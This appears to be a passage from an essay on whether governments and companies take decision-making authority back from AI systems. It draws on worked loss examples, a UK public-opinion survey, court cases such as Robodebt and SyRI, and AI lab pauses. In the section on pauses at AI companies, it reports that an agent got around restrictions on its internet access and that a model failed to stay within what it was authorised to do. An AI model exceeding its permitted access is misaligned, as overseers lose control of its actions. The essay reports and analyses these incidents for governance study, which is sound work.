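With a V of 0.08, the staff are barely more accurate than always spending half the fund, which would give a loss of 0.083. The office is right to keep the AI system, because the system now makes better decisions than its staff would. But the office's loss of 0.04 is twice what it would have been if it had never delegated and its staff had stayed in practice. In the bonus example, the principal could always avoid this kind of loss by declining to delegate.

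The timing of the incident can therefore matter as much as its severity. If V starts at 0.02 and grows by 20 percent a year, it passes 0.04 in the fourth year. The same incident would lead those who delegated to take authority back in year three but not in year four. Skills may fade more slowly, or hardly at all in offices that keep practising, so the example doesn't show which outcome is more likely for AI.

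The office could also keep the system but cap spending at 80 percent of the fund. With a bias of 0.2, the cap reduces the loss from 0.04 to 0.029. An office whose skills have faded should do this. An observer might count the cap as a retreat from delegation, although the system would still make most of the decisions.

#### What it costs to go back

The rule compares the two options for a single year, but skills can recover over time. Suppose the office with faded skills takes the work back, and its V falls from 0.08 in the first year to 0.06, 0.04 and then 0.02 as the staff relearn the job. Compared with keeping the uncapped system, the office is worse off by 0.04 in the first year and 0.02 in the second. It breaks even in the third year, gains 0.02 in each later year, and recovers its losses by the end of the sixth. A patient office would therefore take the work back, but an official who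 expects to leave in four years would not.

Recruiting staff and replacing software cost money as well. If these switching costs equal a loss of 0.1, even the office whose skills are intact needs five years to benefit from taking authority back. It would also lose whatever the AI system saves in wages.

Competition can stop a company from taking authority back from its AI system even when its staff have kept their skills and switching is free. Suppose the company would gain 0.02 a year from better decisions if it took authority back, but would lose customers worth 0.03 a year to faster rivals. It keeps the system, even though every company would be better off if they all took authority back together, as in the 100-firm example.

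A benefits office doesn't have rivals in this sense, but an army does, so we should expect more retreats in domestic administration than in business or defence. We should also expect some retreats to be short, because an office with a V of 0.02 should delegate again if the developer fixes the fault and the bias really falls back to 0.1.

### What people in Britain want from their government

Voters could make officials take authority back from AI even when the officials would prefer not to. The British survey experiment in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* provides some evidence about when voters would want this. Wuttke and colleagues recruited 1,201 people through the online platform Prolific, chosen to resemble the UK population in sex, age and political affiliation, and analysed the answers of 1,198.

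Each participant read three descriptions in which either officials or AI did the work. All the descriptions of AI mentioned its benefits, and some added a warning. After each one, participants rated how much they felt the country was losing control over government decisions.

| Description | Perceived loss of control, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 4.14 |
| AI does it, with benefits | 4.50 |
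| The government comes to depend on AI | 5.43 |
| Citizens can't effectively challenge AI decisions | 5.36 |
| Nobody can properly see how AI decides | 5.43 |

Average trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71 when only the benefits were described. Each of the three warnings lowered trust below its level when officials did the work. The warning about dependency also raised the share of people who felt a lack of control from 45 to 82 percent. In the three groups that read a warning, 66 to 71 percent wanted the state to use less AI.

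This could weaken the ratchet. Suppose the office with faded skills would also lose votes worth 0.05 by keeping the AI system. Its total loss from keeping the system would be 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.09, which is more than 0.08, so it would withdraw the system. Voters would gain control but get worse decisions for a time.

But the participants were reacting to a paragraph about the risk, and they had to wait 30 seconds before continuing. Most voters won't read such a paragraph about their tax office. They may learn that the government depends on AI only when something goes wrong, and by then reducing that dependence would be expensive.

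Wuttke and colleagues base their claim that early success leads governments to depend on AI on theory and earlier research on institutions. Their experiment measured how people feel about such dependency, so it can't show how often governments become dependent.

### Governments that inherit an AI system

The people who introduce an AI system are often out of office by the time anyone wants to remove it. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) studies what a later government can do with the system it inherits. Its model concerns the rules, tests and records a government needs before it can use AI in administration, because officials must be able to defend each decision in law.

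Those rules make open abuse easier to detect but can help people hide abuse, because anyone inside the government can learn which actions pass review. Peterson imagines a leader who wants to use a regulator against political opponents while appearing to obey the law. With human officials, he would have to persuade many people to interpret the rules selectively, and some might refuse or talk to a journalist. With an AI review system, his staff could revise each case until it passed.

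More standardised rules can therefore help at first and do harm later. In this invented example, the government first introduces basic records and then makes its review criteria the same in all departments.

| Stage | Chance that open abuse succeeds | Chance that hidden abuse succeeds | Chance that either succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few rules | 40% | 5% | 43% |
| Basic records | 10% | 10% | 19% |
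| Uniform criteria | 8% | 20% | 26% |

The risk also grows with the number of offices that use the system. Suppose a hostile government can make 20 attempts in each office, and each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of producing an abuse that passes review and lasts long enough to do damage. With 10 offices, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 18 percent. With 100 offices, it is 86 percent.

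Peterson then asks what happens if a temporary crisis, such as pressure to cut costs, pushes a government to expand the system this far. A later democratic government may want to remove the danger, but it inherits the 100 offices and the procedures built around them. It can make the review process harder to exploit, for instance by separating the people who test decisions from those who carry them out. If each round of such repairs halved the chance that an attempt succeeds, three rounds would reduce the overall risk from 86 percent to 63, then 39, then 22 percent.

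If a round is worth doing only when it lowers the risk by at least 20 percentage points, the government will stop after two, because the third would lower it by only 17. The risk will then be 39 percent, about twice what it was with 10 offices. In this way, Peterson's partial retreat improves the system but still leaves the country more exposed than it was before the crisis.

The model has no data behind it, and it rules out a full retreat by assuming that the number of offices stays fixed after the crisis. Peterson also acknowledges that clearer rules might leave so few disputed cases that hidden abuse becomes harder. His prediction is still useful because researchers can test it. If it is right, governments will reduce their use of AI after a crisis ends, but not to its earlier level, especially where they had installed a lot of it.

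### Authority that courts took back

Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch system SyRI are two prominent cases in which a government gave up an automated system. Neither used the kind of AI now spreading through governments.

From 2016 the Australian government used Robodebt to reclaim welfare payments from people it thought had earned too much. The scheme compared welfare records with tax records and often spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging made it look as if she had earned A$1,000 a fortnight while she was on benefits, so the government could demand money she didn't owe.

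People complained loudly within months, but the government didn't stop relying on averaging until November 2019, when it conceded in a court case that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. In 2020 it promised refunds of about A$720 million. The complaints worked as a fire alarm in that they made the problem widely known, but it took a legal challenge to make the government respond.

SyRI, a Dutch government system, combined records from several public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind it violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders couldn't check how the system worked. The government didn't appeal. The ruling ended SyRI, but the court accepted that the state could use new technology against fraud.

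American courts have also withdrawn authority from human experts. Under the 1984 *Chevron* decision, judges often deferred to an agency's interpretation of an unclear law, until the Supreme Court ended this practice in 2024. Caputo (2025) writes in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* that the Court decided deference gave agencies too much autonomy and too little oversight.

All three cases fit the rule. Caseworkers could still check a person's income, investigators could still look for fraud, and judges had never stopped interpreting laws, so the people taking the work back could do it reasonably well. None of these institutions had a commercial rival that would benefit from its retreat. But the institutions retreated in all three cases, so we can't use them to estimate how often governments keep systems that work badly.

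The Australian and Dutch cases also suggest that taking authority back may depend on somebody other than the principal. Both governments had chosen their systems, and gave them up only after being taken to court. Caputo argues that judges can supervise experts they don't fully understand by requiring them to give their real reasons, consider all the evidence and let the public comment. He suggests similar requirements for AI, and thinks AI systems might eventually be easier to check than human agencies. Courts could then order a government to take authority back without being able to do the AI system's work themselves. They would still need to recognise a false explanation, and a government whose own skills had weakened would struggle to obey the order.

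### Pauses at AI companies

AI companies have more expertise than governments and face much stronger competition. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

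OpenAI went further after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access on 20 September. The company said it would pause all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models, and would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. There were no reports of a restart by early October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) reported that the company had also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after internal tests in which the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

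These decisions are evidence that companies will accept delays after an incident, even with rivals close behind. They are weaker evidence that companies will take back authority they have already given to AI, which is what matters for gradual disempowerment. Pausing a training run delays a future agent, and shelving a model withholds authority it never had. Only the pause on using models with tools took away work that AI systems were already doing. The August pauses were also short, and OpenAI then trained and released a more capable model. This looks more like the cap in the repair-fund example than a decision to return the work to people.

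### Where delegation is still growing

The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* reports that in April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget told every federal agency to speed up its use of AI and remove barriers to it. By 13 April 2026 the government's inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI, and agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of them.

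Agencies classified 445 of the uses as high-impact, meaning they can shape a decision with legal or other serious consequences for a citizen. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 of these, the Justice Department 114 and Homeland Security 55, which together make up 86 percent.

The inventory counts projects, so a tool that summarises emails counts the same as one that helps decide thousands of claims. A single year's total also can't establish a ratchet, in which authority is delegated to AI and not taken back. To look for one, researchers would need to know how many uses agencies had abandoned, why, and whether people or newer AI systems took over the work.

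Another relevant question is whether agencies still employ people who could do the work. Pieroni and Rossello Roig (2026), in *AI adoption in bureaucracies*, examined employment in US federal agencies from 2019 to 2024. In agencies whose workforce shifted towards occupations more exposed to AI, the share of routine jobs fell and the share of expert jobs grew. This is some evidence against the idea that agencies exposed to AI lose their experts.

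But exposure here means that AI could in principle affect an occupation's tasks. Pieroni and Rossello Roig didn't measure whether anyone was using AI. Each occupation's score is also fixed, so an agency's exposure changes only when its mix of staff changes. Their data end before the government's order to speed up. Even a growing number of experts might not protect an agency for long if experts have usually learned the work in the routine jobs that are disappearing.

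Anthropic's own research is the clearest example of fast growth. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

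The increase happened in the same months that Anthropic paused some of its riskier training. A company can therefore restrict AI in one area after an incident while delegating much more to it in another. For now, Anthropic could probably take the work back with moderate difficulty, since its researchers were leading nearly all of it in February. That will become harder if they stop practising, or if the company comes to depend on a pace of research that people can't match.
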